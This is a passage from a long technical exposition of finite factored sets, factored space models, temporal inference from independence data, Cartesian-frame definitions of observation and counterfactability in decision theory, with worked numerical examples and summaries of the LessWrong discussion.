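Soundness follows almost directly from the definition. Suppose two questions X and Y have disjoint histories given Z. Once Z is answered, the factors in X's history determine X, and the factors outside that history determine Y. The second condition makes these two groups of factors independent given Z, so X and Y are also independent given Z.

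Completeness takes most of the work. In outline, the proof runs as follows.

1. Call a factor irrelevant to X given Z if changing the probabilities of its answers, and nothing else, never changes the conditional probability of any answer to X.
2. Suppose X and Y are independent given Z under every distribution covered. Take two of these distributions, P and Q, that differ in a single factor but agree about which events have probability zero. Their average also keeps the factors independent, so X and Y are independent under it too.
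3. Let some answer to X have conditional probability p under P and q under Q, and let some answer to Y have p′ and q′. Under the average distribution, these answers have probabilities wp + (1 − w)q and wp′ + (1 − w)q′, for some weight w strictly between 0 and 1. Both occur together with probability wpp′ + (1 − w)qq′. Setting this equal to the product of the other two gives w(1 − w)(p − q)(p′ − q′) = 0. Either p = q or p′ = q′, so the change from P to Q cannot affect both X and Y.
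4. One change to a factor might still affect X while a different change to the same factor affects Y. Mayer rules this out by moving gradually from one pair of distributions to another, along a path on which the relevant differences are polynomials. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere has only finitely many zeros. If any change affects X, changes arbitrarily close to every other change must affect X too, and these cannot affect Y. By continuity, no change to the factor affects Y.
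5. Every factor is therefore irrelevant to X or irrelevant to Y. Mayer finally proves that a history contains exactly the factors that are not irrelevant, so the histories of X and Y share none.

When there are infinitely many factors, the fourth step also needs an approximation with finitely many factors. Garrabrant's 2021 proof relied on factoring polynomials, which Mayer says no longer works in the infinite case. Garrabrant also contributed to the newer argument by reducing part of its finite version from an induction to a single step.

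The same technique shows that accidental independence is rare. If two histories overlap, the distributions under which the questions happen to be independent form a closed, nowhere dense set, so each has others arbitrarily close to it under which the questions are dependent. This gives the assumption of general position a precise basis, though real systems can still have the exceptional values, as a fair coin does.

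The theorem largely meets Garrabrant's request for a version with finitely many factors of any size, but it changes the definition of history and holds only relative to a reference distribution. Mayer also proves that the five known rules of orthogonality hold in the infinite setting. The proof does not address whether those rules are enough to characterize orthogonality, as Garrabrant had asked.

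Several cases remain outside the theory:

- **All distributions at once.** Mayer conjectures that one could do without the reference distribution by assigning sets of factors to events instead of single outcomes.
- **Dependent building blocks.** In a Markov process, each state depends on the one before it. Mayer thinks the theory very probably extends to such processes in discrete time, because one can still choose each conditional probability separately.
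- **Continuous time.** Here the conditional probabilities constrain one another. Changing the link between two moments generally produces something that is no longer a Markov process, and Mayer does not know how to generalize the theory. Garrabrant's hope for an account of continuous time is therefore still open.
- **Forbidden combinations.** It is unclear whether the theory can accommodate a rule that certain combinations of answers must have probability zero.

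Mayer's main application is to structural causal models, Pearl's more detailed version of causal graphs. In such a model, each observed variable is a function of its direct causes and its own background variable. The background variables are independent, so they can serve as the factors. Mayer gives a toy example with two observed quantities, V₁ and V₂, in which V₁ is independent of the sum V₁ + V₂, and not through a numerical coincidence. The histories of V₁ and the sum therefore share no factors. But V₁ equals the sum minus V₂, so every factor in the history of V₁ must be in the history of the sum or of V₂. None is in the history of the sum, so all of them are in the history of V₂. If every observed variable really needs its own background variable, this means V₁ is a direct or indirect cause of V₂. The argument works for real numbers, which the 2021 theory could not handle.

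### Factored space models

Mayer's paper extends the theory to infinite sets. *Factored Space Models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) keeps to finite sets and presents the framework as an alternative to causal graphs. The space consists of all combinations of one value from each of a family of finite sets, called factors. A function maps each combination to an observation, as in Garrabrant's 2021 models. For a factored space model, there must also be a probability distribution on the space that makes the factors independent and reproduces the observed probabilities.

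Such a model always exists, because one can use a single factor that specifies the observation. The existence of a factored space model alone therefore gives no information about a system's structure. The interesting models are those in which orthogonality matches the observed independences exactly. In work on causal graphs, a graph with the corresponding property is called a perfect map.

The paper openly describes factored space models as a reframing of the models of 2021, and much of it is restatement:

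| Element | Garrabrant's 2021 paper | Later papers |
|---|---|---|
| Factors | Partitions of a given set | Coordinates from which one builds the set |
| Orthogonality and "before" | Defined for finite sets | The same for finite sets, renamed structural independence and structural time |
| Fundamental theorem | Proved for finite sets | New proof for finite sets, and Mayer's extension to infinite ones |
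| Relation to causal graphs | Source of ideas and comparisons | Explicit translation of any finite graph |

Moving from partitions to coordinates makes the framework look more like ordinary probability theory, in which a question is a random variable, but doesn't change which finite problems it can solve. Mayer had posted *A reformulation of Finite Factored Sets* on LessWrong in July 2023. The joint paper's statement of contributions credits Mayer with the new formalism and the new proof, and Magdalena Wache with clarifying the relation to causal graphs and writing most of the text.

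The case for an alternative rests on deterministic relations. The temperature of a gas, for example, is a function of the energies of its particles, and the position of an object in a picture is a function of the pixels. A model that describes a system at several levels of detail has to include such variables. Garrabrant already gave this as a motive in 2021, because Pearl's inference methods work poorly with variables that determine one another. The 2024 paper adds an argument that no causal graph can represent certain cases correctly.

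That argument concerns d-separation, the standard test for independence in a causal graph. Two nodes are d-separated if the known variables block every path between them, whichever way the arrows point. A known variable in the middle of a path normally blocks it. The exception is a variable where two arrows on the path meet, which blocks the path until its value is known. Two independent coin flips, for instance, become dependent once one learns whether they match.

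In the paper's main example, X is a list of numbers, Y is their mean, and Z is the mean plus some independent noise. Three facts hold:

- Given the mean, the list is independent of Z, because the individual numbers say nothing more about Z.
- Given the list, the mean is independent of Z, because the list already determines the mean.
- The list and the mean together are not independent of Z.

No causal graph can match all three facts, because d-separation satisfies a rule called intersection, under which the first two would imply that the list and the mean together are independent of Z. The natural graph, X → Y → Z, represents the first fact but misses the second, because knowing X cannot block the direct arrow from Y to Z. Garrabrant and colleagues add that D-separation (with a capital D), an older extension of the test to deterministic variables, also fails here.

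Factored spaces handle the example without special treatment. Let the list consist of two independent bits, so that the mean is 0, 1/2 or 1, and let the noise be a third factor. The definitions then give these histories:

| What one knows | History of the list | History of the mean | History of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | {first bit, second bit} | {first bit, second bit} | {first bit, second bit, noise} |
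| The mean is 0 or 1 | Empty | Empty | {noise} |
| The mean is 1/2 | {first bit, second bit} | Empty | {noise} |
| The whole list | Empty | Empty | {noise} |

In the first row, the histories of the list and Z overlap, so the two are not orthogonal. Given the mean, the history of the list never contains the noise and the history of Z contains only the noise, so the two are orthogonal. Given the whole list, the mean has an empty history, which is disjoint from every other history. The theory reproduces all three facts because orthogonality does not obey the intersection rule. In this respect, orthogonality is closer to statistical independence than d-separation is.

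The example establishes the paper's technical claim, which concerns only independence. Researchers on causal abstraction usually build a separate causal model for each level of detail and study the maps between them. Garrabrant and colleagues instead put the levels into one model and obtain a test for independence that works across them. Unlike causal graphs, the new models as defined in the paper have no counterpart to an intervention, the operation in Pearl's theory that sets a variable to a chosen value and predicts what follows. Garrabrant and colleagues also mention interpreting neural networks as a possible application but do not develop it.

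### Translating causal graphs

Any finite causal graph can nevertheless be turned into a factored space model. For each variable, the construction creates one factor for every combination of values that its direct causes might take. Each factor records the value the variable would have given that combination.

Take a graph with one arrow, from "is it raining?" to "is the sidewalk wet?". Rain has no causes in the graph, so it contributes one factor. The sidewalk contributes two, since its one cause has two possible values. The three independent factors are:

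- Is it raining?
- Would the sidewalk be wet if it rained?
- Would the sidewalk be wet if it did not rain?

These yield eight combinations but only four observable situations, because the weather determines which of the last two factors matters:

| Is it raining? | Wet if it rained? | Wet if it did not? | What one observes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Either | Rain, wet sidewalk |
| Yes | No | Either | Rain, dry sidewalk |
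| No | Either | Yes | No rain, wet sidewalk |
| No | Either | No | No rain, dry sidewalk |

Suppose the three factors have the answer "yes" with probabilities 0.3, 0.9 and 0.1. The chance of rain and a wet sidewalk is then 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the chance of a wet sidewalk without rain is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The translation loses nothing because the original graph uses the same three numbers, the probability of rain and the probabilities of a wet sidewalk with and without rain. If rain and no rain both have positive probability, each distribution that fits the graph corresponds to exactly one distribution on the three factors.

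The histories also reproduce the arrow. The history of "is it raining?" contains one factor, while the history of "is the sidewalk wet?" contains all three, so rain is strictly before the wet sidewalk. Garrabrant and colleagues prove in general that one node is an ancestor of another in the graph exactly when the first is strictly before the second in the factored space, and that two groups of nodes are d-separated exactly when they are orthogonal. Mayer points out that d-separation and the ancestor relation together determine the graph, and argues that in this sense the newer theory generalizes Pearl's.

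One step of that argument has a gap as printed. Garrabrant and colleagues state that the classical theorem on d-separation follows from their own theorem, but their proof that d-separation matches orthogonality already uses the classical theorem. The match is not in doubt, but deriving the classical theorem independently would require proving the match directly, which they say is possible but do not do.

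The translation also assumes that how the sidewalk would behave in rain is independent of how it would behave without rain. Observations cannot test this, because each day shows only how the sidewalk behaves in that day's weather. If a blocked drain made the sidewalk more likely to be wet in both cases, the two behaviours would be correlated, but the observed frequencies of rain and wet sidewalks could be exactly the same. The assumption does not affect statements about the graph's own variables, but it matters for anyone who treats the factors as a description of what would have happened.

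The models can also become large. Adding a sprinkler as a second cause means the sidewalk needs four factors, one for each combination of rain and sprinkler. Rain and the sprinkler need one factor each, so the model has six factors and 64 combinations of factor values for eight observable situations. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 factors of its own.

J Bostock wrote two LessWrong posts about translating in the opposite direction, *From Finite Factors to Bayes Nets* (23 January 2024) and *Finite Factored Sets to Bayes Nets Part 2* (3 February 2024). A Bayes net is a causal graph together with a probability distribution that fits it. The paper by Garrabrant and colleagues, published later that year, shows that no such translation can preserve every independence among a given set of variables. Besides the example of the mean, they use a model with a single factor that takes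 the value 0, 1 or 2. One variable is the value itself, and another records whether it is greater than zero. The first variable determines the second, so given the first, the second is independent of everything, including itself. No graph with these two variables as its nodes can express this, because d-separation never separates a node from itself unless that node is conditioned on.

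## Inferring time from data

To infer time from data, one first treats the questions that are independent in the data as orthogonal, and all others as not orthogonal. One then looks for a time order that holds in every factored set model consistent with these orthogonality judgments.

In his talk, Garrabrant illustrated the method with two yes-or-no variables, the fewest that can be ordered. If X and Y are dependent, causal graphs can't be used to tell which comes first, because X may cause Y, Y may cause X, or something else may cause both, and each of these graphs can produce any probabilities that X and Y might have. Garrabrant suggested that the saying "correlation does not imply causation" comes from this case. Pearl's methods need more variables to rule out any of the graphs from the pattern of independences.

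### The two-variable proof

Let X and Y be bits, and let D be X xor Y, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Garrabrant proved that if X is orthogonal to D, and D can take both values, then X is strictly before Y.

1. Any two of X, Y and D determine the third. The factors that settle Y and D together also settle X, so every factor in X's history is in the history of Y or of D.
2. X is orthogonal to D, so no factor in X's history is in D's. All of them must be in Y's, which means that X is before Y.
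3. The same argument with X and D exchanged shows that Y's history also contains all of D's.
4. D can take both values, so its history contains at least one factor. That factor is in Y's history and not in X's, so X is strictly before Y.

The conclusion holds in every model that fits these facts, including models with hidden factors. D has to vary, but X does not. If D never varied, Y would be a copy of X or its reverse, and X and Y would have the same history. One line of the printed proof has an intersection sign where there should be a union sign, but the version in the talk is correct.

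For a numerical case, let X be 1 with probability 0.3, let D be 1 with probability 0.2 independently of X, and let Y be X xor D. Someone who records only X and Y will find these frequencies in the long run:

| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.70 |
| X = 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The same records determine D, which is 1 in the two cells where X and Y differ. Two bits are independent exactly when the probability that both are 1 equals the product of their separate probabilities of being 1.

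| Pair | Probability that both are 1 | Product of the separate probabilities | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and D | 0.06 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | Yes |
| X and Y | 0.24 | 0.3 × 0.38 = 0.114 | No |
| Y and D | 0.14 | 0.38 × 0.2 = 0.076 | No |

Only X and D are independent, so X is strictly before Y. By the same proof, so is D.

Y is a copy of X that is wrong one time in five, whether X is 0 or 1. But the error rate does depend on the value of Y. It is about 10% when Y is 0 and about 37% when Y is 1.

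A sceptic can still put Y first. Let Y be 1 with probability 0.38, and let X be a copy of Y with those two error rates (3/31 and 7/19). This produces the same table. The corresponding factored set has three factors, one for Y and one for each kind of error. The histories of X and D both contain all three, so X and D would not be orthogonal and their independence would be a coincidence. Raising the probability that Y is 1 from 0.38 to 0.5 would destroy it. If X comes first, X and D stay independent whatever values replace 0.3 and 0.2.

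The data therefore exclude the account in which Y comes first only under the assumption of general position. Pearl's methods rely on a similar assumption, as the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano noted in the discussion under Garrabrant's transcript. Statisticians can also order two variables by making further assumptions, for example that effects are linear and the errors are independent and not normally distributed. The contrast with causal graphs is therefore fair only for methods that use only independences among the variables they start with.

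Garrabrant's contribution is to count D as a variable even though nobody listed it. If someone did list it, a standard method for causal graphs would infer the same order, provided there were no hidden common causes, because X and D are independent and each is related to Y. Two arrows meeting at Y produce this pattern in data. But adding every definable question as a variable soon produces deterministic relations, which Pearl's standard methods handle badly.

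In the discussion, Garrabrant explained why he did not want to rely on a given list of variables. A study of smoking might record tar and cancer, or it might record "how much bad stuff is in your body" and the ratio of tar to cancer. The choice affects the causal graph, and no observation shows which choice is right. The two-variable method can start from four unlabelled worlds with probabilities 0.56, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.24. These can be split into two pairs in three ways, which correspond to X, Y and D. Only the splits for X and D are independent of each other, so X and D are basic and Y is derived from them.

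Garrabrant's paper also has an example with a third bit, Z, which is an unreliable copy of Y. He assumes that X is orthogonal to D, that X and D are each orthogonal to Z given Y but not otherwise, and that Y does not fully determine Z. It follows that X is strictly before Y, and Y is strictly before Z. A causal graph with only X, Y and Z as variables could not determine this order, because X and Z are independent given Y whether the arrows run from X through Y to Z, from Z through Y to X, or from Y to both.

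The proof of this order uses conditional history:

- For someone who knows Y, X and D determine each other, so X's history given Y contains every factor in Y's history.
- Z's history given Y must avoid all of these factors.
- Z still depends on X when Y is unknown, so some of the factors must influence Z, and they can do so only through Y.
- Every factor that affects Y therefore affects Z. Z also has a factor of its own, because Y does not settle it.

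To show that the assumptions are consistent, Garrabrant gives a model with 12 elements for the eight observable worlds. Its third factor has three possible values, which set Z to 0, to 1, or to the value of Y.

Garrabrant told his audience that he had not spent much time on temporal inference and had only these two proofs of concept. He also said that Pearl's method allows some inferences that factored sets do not, because it starts from a given list of variables, which is extra information.

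### Accidental independence

The method fails when probabilities take special values. Suppose X and Y are both 0 with probability 0.4 and both 1 with probability 0.4, and each of the two ways they can differ has probability 0.1. Then X and Y are each 1 with probability 0.5, and D, which is 1 when they differ, is 1 with probability 0.2. X and D are both 1 with probability 0.1, which equals 0.5 × 0.2, so they are independent. The same is true of Y and D.

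Treating both independences as orthogonality gives a contradiction. Y's history must contain all of D's factors because X is orthogonal to D, but none of them because Y is also orthogonal to D. D would then have no factors and could never vary, but it is 1 in a fifth of cases, so no factored set model fits.

This table is symmetrical in X and Y, so it gives no evidence of direction. The method yields an inconsistency when the right answer is "unknown", which is a problem because fair coins are common. Garrabrant's answer is to assume that the probabilities are in general position, since probabilities picked at random from a continuous range would have zero chance of hitting such values. He acknowledged in the paper that this leaves a gap. Logical Induction is likely to assign a uniform distribution over four possibilities often when it gives probabilities to mathematical statements, and Garrabrant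 called this a major obstacle to inferring an order among those statements.

A commenter on the talk agreed that such cases have probability zero, but said that the independence the method needs is also a special case. Let X be "this person has a car on Monday" and Y "this person has a car on Tuesday". If people without cars are more likely to get one than owners are to lose theirs, then X and D are dependent, and the theorem gives no order. The commenter asked what distinguishes acceptable coincidences from unacceptable ones.

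Garrabrant replied that if X is orthogonal to D, then X is before Y, but X can be before Y without being orthogonal to D. He added that whether a distribution is in general position depends on the kind of structure considered. A distribution that would be a coincidence in any causal graph may be typical of some factored set, and one that would be a coincidence in any factored set may be typical of a factored set with symmetries. This makes the assumption of general position coherent, but anyone using the method must decide which kinds of structure to consider before judging whether the data are typical.

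Finite samples make this harder, because a near-coincidence is hard to tell from an exact one. In the worked example, where X is 1 with probability 0.3, a standard test at the 5% level needs about 70 observations to detect the dependence between Y and D four times out of five. If X were 1 with probability 0.51, it would need about 30,000.

The commenter cousin_it raised a physical version of the problem. After a long time, a system such as a gas becomes a "soup" with no obvious correlations, so its final state seems to contain many orthogonal variables. Garrabrant answered that these would be false positives, and only approximately orthogonal. Exact probabilities would be enough to rule them out, but mixing makes the approximation very good. If ten independent bits are each 1 with probability 0.2, their xor is 1 with probability 0.497, and few experiments could distinguish it from a fair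 coin.

If physical laws can run backwards, the final state contains all the information in the first. Garrabrant gave the example of two cells: X, which stays the same, and a second cell that becomes the xor of both at each step. With the probabilities used above, 0.3 and 0.2, the cells start out independent. One step later they are X and Y, which are dependent. The starting state can therefore be distinguished from the next one, even though each determines the other. After one more step, the cells return to their starting values.

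### What "before" means

Even if the inference is sound and X is strictly before Y, this order need not match the order in which people learn things, as the envelope example showed. Besides the version in which Bob tells Alice, cousin_it gave two others. In one, Alice and Bob look separately, and her three envelopes are among his ten. In the other, Alice looks at three and tells Bob, who then looks at seven more. Alice's knowledge is strictly before Bob's in all three versions.

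Two further cases seemed worse to the commenter. In one, Bob also has an envelope with a random bit, which decides whether he tells Alice about the first three envelopes or the next three. Alice's knowledge then depends on six envelopes and the random bit, and it is still strictly before Bob's, although she learned everything from him. In the other, Alice tells Bob about three envelopes but not a fourth. Her knowledge is not before his, but it would be if she later forgot the fourth, as if forgetting had taken her back in time.

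Garrabrant rejected the idea that a single thing moves through time. When Alice forgets something, her remaining knowledge is a coarser variable than her earlier knowledge, and different variables can have different places in the temporal order.

Christiano defended the definition more fully. He argued that if Alice could misperceive what is in the envelopes, her perception depends on more than their contents and is no longer automatically before Bob's. If she could not, her perception cannot change unless the contents do. People may still imagine changing only her perception, but Christiano thought a model should include such a case only if it is possible as far as the reasoner knows. In his view, decision theory should not depend on what happens in obviously impossible worlds. Garrabrant endorsed this, "at least locally", and said it pointed to what seemed the largest disagreement between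 his theory of time and Pearl's.

We can check Christiano's argument on the three original versions by assuming that Alice and Bob can each make an independent mistake in taking in what they see or hear, and adding a factor for each possible mistake.

| What happens | If nobody can make mistakes | If both can make mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob look separately | Alice's knowledge is before Bob's | Neither is before the other |
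| Alice looks and tells Bob | Alice's knowledge is before Bob's | Alice's knowledge is before Bob's |
| Bob looks and tells Alice | Alice's knowledge is before Bob's | Neither is before the other |

Allowing for mistakes removes the two misleading answers and keeps the one that matches the flow of information. But when Bob tells Alice, his knowledge is still not ordered before hers, even though he knew first, because she hears about only three of his ten envelopes.

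When cousin_it asked what a scientist could conclude from an inferred "before", Garrabrant admitted, "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign." He then offered several possible conclusions:

- Someone reasoning about the situation is more likely to know X without knowing Y than to know Y without knowing X.
- If X and Y both appear in some causal graph that has no deterministic relations and no accidental independences, that graph has a path from X to Y.
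- Anything orthogonal to Y is orthogonal to X, so whatever is useless for learning about Y is also useless for learning about X.

The last of these is equivalent to the definition of "before", so it is certain but adds no information. The conclusion about causal graphs is closest to what a scientist would want, but it holds only if such a graph exists.

### Christiano's restatement

Christiano also recast the framework in terms closer to standard causal modelling. He started from causal graphs in which each variable has its own independent noise variable, like the background variables in Pearl's structural causal models. A factored set has the noise variables but no graph, so an observation can be any function of them, and its history is the set of noise variables it depends on. In the worked example, X and D are the noise variables and Y is a function of both.

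Christiano considered one alternative, letting causal graphs include variables that are fixed functions of others. Causal graphs can then represent the same distributions as finite factored sets. But everything one observes might be a function of hidden noise, with no arrows between the observations, so the graph would give little information about how they are related. Christiano thought history was the most natural way to recover something like causal structure in that situation. He said he would expect to change his mind if someone found a case where the definitions felt wrong, or an equally compelling alternative.

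Christiano thought the real change from Pearl's approach is that observations can be arbitrary functions of the noise. In his view, the name "finite factored sets" emphasizes the wrong thing, because dividing the world into factors resembles the ordinary choice of variables. He called that difference from Pearl "basically a red herring". Another commenter, Koen Holtman, thought the name served a purpose because it draws attention to how dividing the world differently can lead to very different causal graphs.

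Garrabrant was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences did not include the number of factorizations of a set, and he said this surprise had biased his naming and presentation. He said he might start with Christiano's approach when introducing the work to researchers who infer causal graphs from data, but he would then discard the graphs.

The choice between factors and noise variables makes little difference to inference from data. The two-variable proof works unchanged if one replaces "factor" with "noise variable". The factored space models of 2024 are closer to Christiano's version than to Garrabrant's original.

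### Interventions

Pearl's theory distinguishes seeing from doing. In the worked example, seeing that Y is 1 raises the probability that X is 1 from 0.3 to 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. If X causes Y, forcing Y to be 1 leaves that probability at 0.3. Pearl writes this intervention as do(Y = 1) and models it by removing the arrow from X to Y. In March 2022, Chris van Merwijk asked on LessWrong what the equivalent is for factored sets.

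Garrabrant's 2021 paper offers a partial substitute. Replacing the answers to some of a world's factors with the answers from another world always produces a possible world. This gives a unique way to change a question's answer only if the answer settles every factor in the question's history. Garrabrant calls such questions counterfactable.

With X and D as the factors, X is counterfactable and Y is not. In a world where X, D and Y are all 0, one can make Y equal to 1 by changing either D or X. Pearl's operator leaves X at 0 because X is a cause of Y. The factored set treats X and D alike and has no arrow to cut.

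Sometimes the ambiguity does not matter. In the three-bit example, Z depends on X and D only through Y, so someone interested only in Z can set Y either way. Garrabrant therefore calls Y counterfactable relative to Z, but not relative to X.

Factored sets differ from Pearl's approach partly because his interventions can describe a world that could never occur, such as one in which the mean of a list changes but the list does not. A factored set contains only worlds the modeller considers possible. The modeller could add a factor for whether someone overrides Y, and with what value. Learning that Y had been overridden would then leave the probability for X at 0.3. But to build that model, the modeller must first decide that overriding Y does not affect X, and a scientist would usually want to learn this kind of causal fact from the inference.

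### Algorithms and tests on data

Applying the method to larger problems requires a procedure, because the number of questions, or partitions of the possible worlds, grows very fast. Two bits give four possible worlds and 15 partitions, three bits give eight worlds and 4,140 partitions, and five bits give 32 worlds and more than 10²⁶ partitions. A complete list of orthogonality facts has an entry for every choice of three partitions, which is about 71 billion for three bits. Garrabrant's proofs need only a few of these facts, because adding more never removes a conclusion.

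Garrabrant described two naive searches. A search through models can show that a proposed order does not follow by finding a model without it. It could show that the order does follow only with a computable limit on model size, and Garrabrant listed finding such a limit among his open problems. A search for proofs like those above can confirm an order but never refute one. Running both searches together would always give an answer if every order that follows had a proof of this kind, but the paper does not show that every such order has one.

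The paper therefore left open whether temporal inference is decidable, meaning that some program always gives the right answer in finite time, and whether it can be done efficiently. In the talk, Garrabrant conjectured that a small limit on model size exists and that some simple function probably computes it.

Garrabrant sketched two extensions. The first would infer time even when no questions are independent. Ten yes-or-no factors have only ten adjustable probabilities, while an arbitrary distribution over 100 observable worlds has 99. The factors can therefore produce only a tiny fraction of the possible distributions, so the observed distribution could reveal something about them. The second extension would handle filtered data, in which some worlds never appear. The paper gives no algorithm for either.

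Thomas Kehrenberg worked through three standard causal structures by hand in *Exploring Finite Factored Sets with some toy examples* (2022). In the first, two input bits affect an output bit. The output is the xor of the inputs unless a six-sided die shows a six, in which case it is 0. The factors are the two input bits and the die. Each input comes strictly before the output, and the inputs are orthogonal until one conditions on the output. Given that the output is 0, for example, each input's history grows to include all three factors. Kehrenberg also recovered the order in a chain of three variables, and found that two effects of a common cause have no order between them but become orthogonal given the cause.

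These results match Pearl's, but Kehrenberg built each factored set from a known causal graph. The exercise therefore checks that the definitions give sensible answers without testing whether anyone can recover an unknown order from data, and Kehrenberg warned that it makes no use of the framework's "more exciting properties". He found it helpful that he could check each step against the full set of possibilities, and thought the rule for conditional history felt closer to a fundamental law than d-separation did. He still considered graphs a good way to picture dependence.

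In July 2026, LessWrong's index listed 29 posts on Garrabrant's framework. Judging by their titles, none presents an algorithm, a program, a test on real data or an answer to the decidability question. The closest is a question David Reber posted in January 2023 about using factored sets for causal representation learning, which tries to find causal variables in raw data. A researcher or an AI system may have since answered the questions about decidability and efficiency that Garrabrant left open in 2021, either in a post whose title doesn't mention it or in work published elsewhere or after July.

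## Using the frameworks to describe agents

Garrabrant developed both frameworks to describe agents, and inferring time from data was secondary. Their most substantial theorem about agency is in the eleventh post of the 2020 sequence on Cartesian frames, where Garrabrant gave eight definitions of what it means for an agent to observe a fact and proved them equivalent.

### Eight definitions of observation

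Two of the definitions directly require that the agent can make its choice depend on the fact. The other six come from three ways of taking a frame apart and putting it back together, each of which has a looser and a more explicit version.

Suppose Alice's flatmate decides whether the two of them eat at home or go out. Alice chooses the dish if they stay in and the restaurant if they don't. Her frame has four rows:

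| Alice's option | Home | Out |
|---|---|---|
| Soup at home, pizza out | soup | pizza |
| Soup at home, Thai out | soup | Thai |
| Curry at home, pizza out | curry | pizza |
| Curry at home, Thai out | curry | Thai |

Alice observes whether they are eating at home, because she has an option for every way of making her choice depend on it.

Under one of the other definitions, a fact is observable if splitting the frame by assuming each possibility in turn, then recombining the parts, gives back the same frame, ignoring duplicate rows and columns. Assuming that they eat at home removes the "out" column and, once duplicate rows are dropped, leaves Alice with two options, soup and curry. Assuming that they go out leaves her with pizza and Thai. When the two small frames are recombined, the environment decides which one applies, and Alice picks an option for each in advance. The result is the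 original table, with four rows and two columns.

Under another definition, a fact is observable if giving the agent control over it and then returning that control to the environment changes nothing. Suppose Alice first controls the flatmate's decision, so that she can pick any of the four meals and the environment has only one option. The decision then returns to the environment, but Alice keeps every way of matching her meal to it. She again chooses one meal for home and one for out, which restores the original table.

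Both tests fail if Alice has to commit to a cuisine before she hears from her flatmate. She then has only two options, "curry at home, Thai out" and "soup at home, pizza out", but either construction produces the four-row table, which includes two plans she doesn't have.

They also fail if Alice makes the decision herself. Her frame then has four rows and a single column. An assumption keeps only the columns in which the assumed fact holds whatever Alice does, so each assumption deletes the only column and leaves nothing to recombine. The round trip moves the decision from Alice to the environment.

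An agent can therefore observe a fact only if the environment alone determines it. This strengthens the earlier result that no fact is both observable and controllable by also excluding facts that the agent can influence in only some environments. The same contradiction arises whenever two of the agent's options give different answers in a single environment.

The remaining approach treats Alice as a team of two. One member picks the dish and has no effect on worlds where they go out, and the other picks the restaurant and has no effect on worlds where they stay in. Garrabrant prefers this definition, although it is more complicated. Under the definition by assumption, each smaller agent reasons as if the other worlds did not exist, which he calls "updateful". The team members are "updateless" because they accept that the other worlds are possible, but their choices make no difference there.

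The theorem shows that these two views agree when observation is perfect. Garrabrant expects them to diverge when observation is only approximate, and thinks the updateless view works better in that case. A team member can have a very small effect on the worlds it is not responsible for, but it is harder to say what it would mean to assume that those worlds almost don't exist.

The direct definitions need no new framework, because game theory already represents what a player knows by the strategies available to them. The equivalence theorem does need a way to split and combine agents, which frames inherit from Chu spaces. The theorem clarifies the connection between knowing a fact and being divisible into parts that each handle one answer. It applies only to complete observation, so if Alice could follow three of the four plans but not "curry at home, pizza out", she would not count as observing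 her flatmate's decision at all.

A reader who checked the proofs found several errors. The equivalence fails if there are no possible worlds, and the team definitions need an exception for an agent with no options. One step in the longest proof was also wrong, and the reader fixed it by removing duplicate columns first. With these corrections, the theorem holds.

### Frames as generalised models

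In 2021, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute related frames to his own formalism, generalised models. A generalised model has a set of features, a set of possible combinations of their values, and a weight for each combination, which can usually be read as a probability. In his slides *“Generalised” models*, Armstrong describes the purpose as automating the extension of categories, including moral ones. For example, when physicists replace the ideal gas laws with a model of moving atoms, they must work out what the old terms refer to in the new model. Armstrong calls this problem model splintering, and thinks it also affects values such as honour when the world changes.

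To turn a frame into a generalised model, Armstrong lists every combination of an agent option, an environment option and a world, and gives positive weight to those where the two options produce that world. In his example, an agent thinks about green or red and either goes for a walk or stays at home, while the environment is either safe or has bears. The frame has four rows, two columns and eight worlds, which makes 64 combinations. Each of the eight consistent ones can have weight 1/8. One can then ignore the colour, which leaves four worlds, and track how the descriptions with and without it correspond.

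Armstrong also tried to prove that every morphism between frames comes from a morphism between generalised models, but his construction has a gap. For example, the morphism between the two umbrella agents sends no option to "carry one only in rain". Armstrong's formula gives that option zero weight in every kind of weather, but his definition requires a positive weight in each. Allowing zero weights would avoid the conflict, but the weights would then no longer show which world the option leads to.

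The translation's weights can represent probabilities, which frames lack. But the weights cover the agent's own options as well as the environment's, and Armstrong did not use them to say what an agent should choose. The post compares two formalisms and does not settle any question about agency that either had left open.

### Counterfactability

Factored sets apply more directly to decisions. Garrabrant posted *Counterfactability* on 7 November 2022, about a year after writing it. He had already used the term in his 2021 paper for questions whose answers one can change in a unique way. The post applies the term to single events and uses it to reinterpret a long-running dispute in decision theory.

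Let W be a description of the world that includes everything one cares about. An event is counterfactable relative to W if, given that it happened, nothing more about how it happened is relevant to W. In the framework's terms, every question that comes before the event, or at the same point in the order, must be orthogonal to W given the event. Replacing the factors in the event's history with their values from any world in which the event occurs then always has the same effect on W.

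The numbers from the two-variable example illustrate this. Suppose 30% of people have a hereditary condition that causes illness and also makes them want to smoke, and that smoking itself is harmless. The usual pattern is that people with the condition smoke and people without it don't, but one person in five goes against this pattern, independently of the condition. "This person smokes" is not counterfactable relative to the condition, because the person may either have the condition and follow the pattern or lack it and go against the pattern.

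Evidential decision theory evaluates an action by what one would expect on learning that one had taken it. Causal decision theory evaluates it by what the action would bring about. Garrabrant shows that both amount to replacing the vague event with a more specific one that is counterfactable:

| Theory | What replaces "smokes" | Chance of the condition if one smokes | Chance if one abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
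| Evidential | One of the two situations, picked at random according to its probability given smoking | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| Causal | A rule of smoking with or without the condition | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A person following the evidential theory would therefore abstain, at least if the illness is serious, while one following the causal theory would smoke if they enjoy it. The causal version also requires a causal graph, which Garrabrant uses to build a factor representing the person's rule for responding to the condition.

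Now suppose the person really chooses between two rules, "smoke whatever my condition is" and "abstain whatever my condition is", independently of the condition. Both options are counterfactable. Learning which rule the person has chosen leaves the chance of the condition at 0.30, so the two theories agree. Garrabrant proves that they agree whenever both theories apply and every option is counterfactable.

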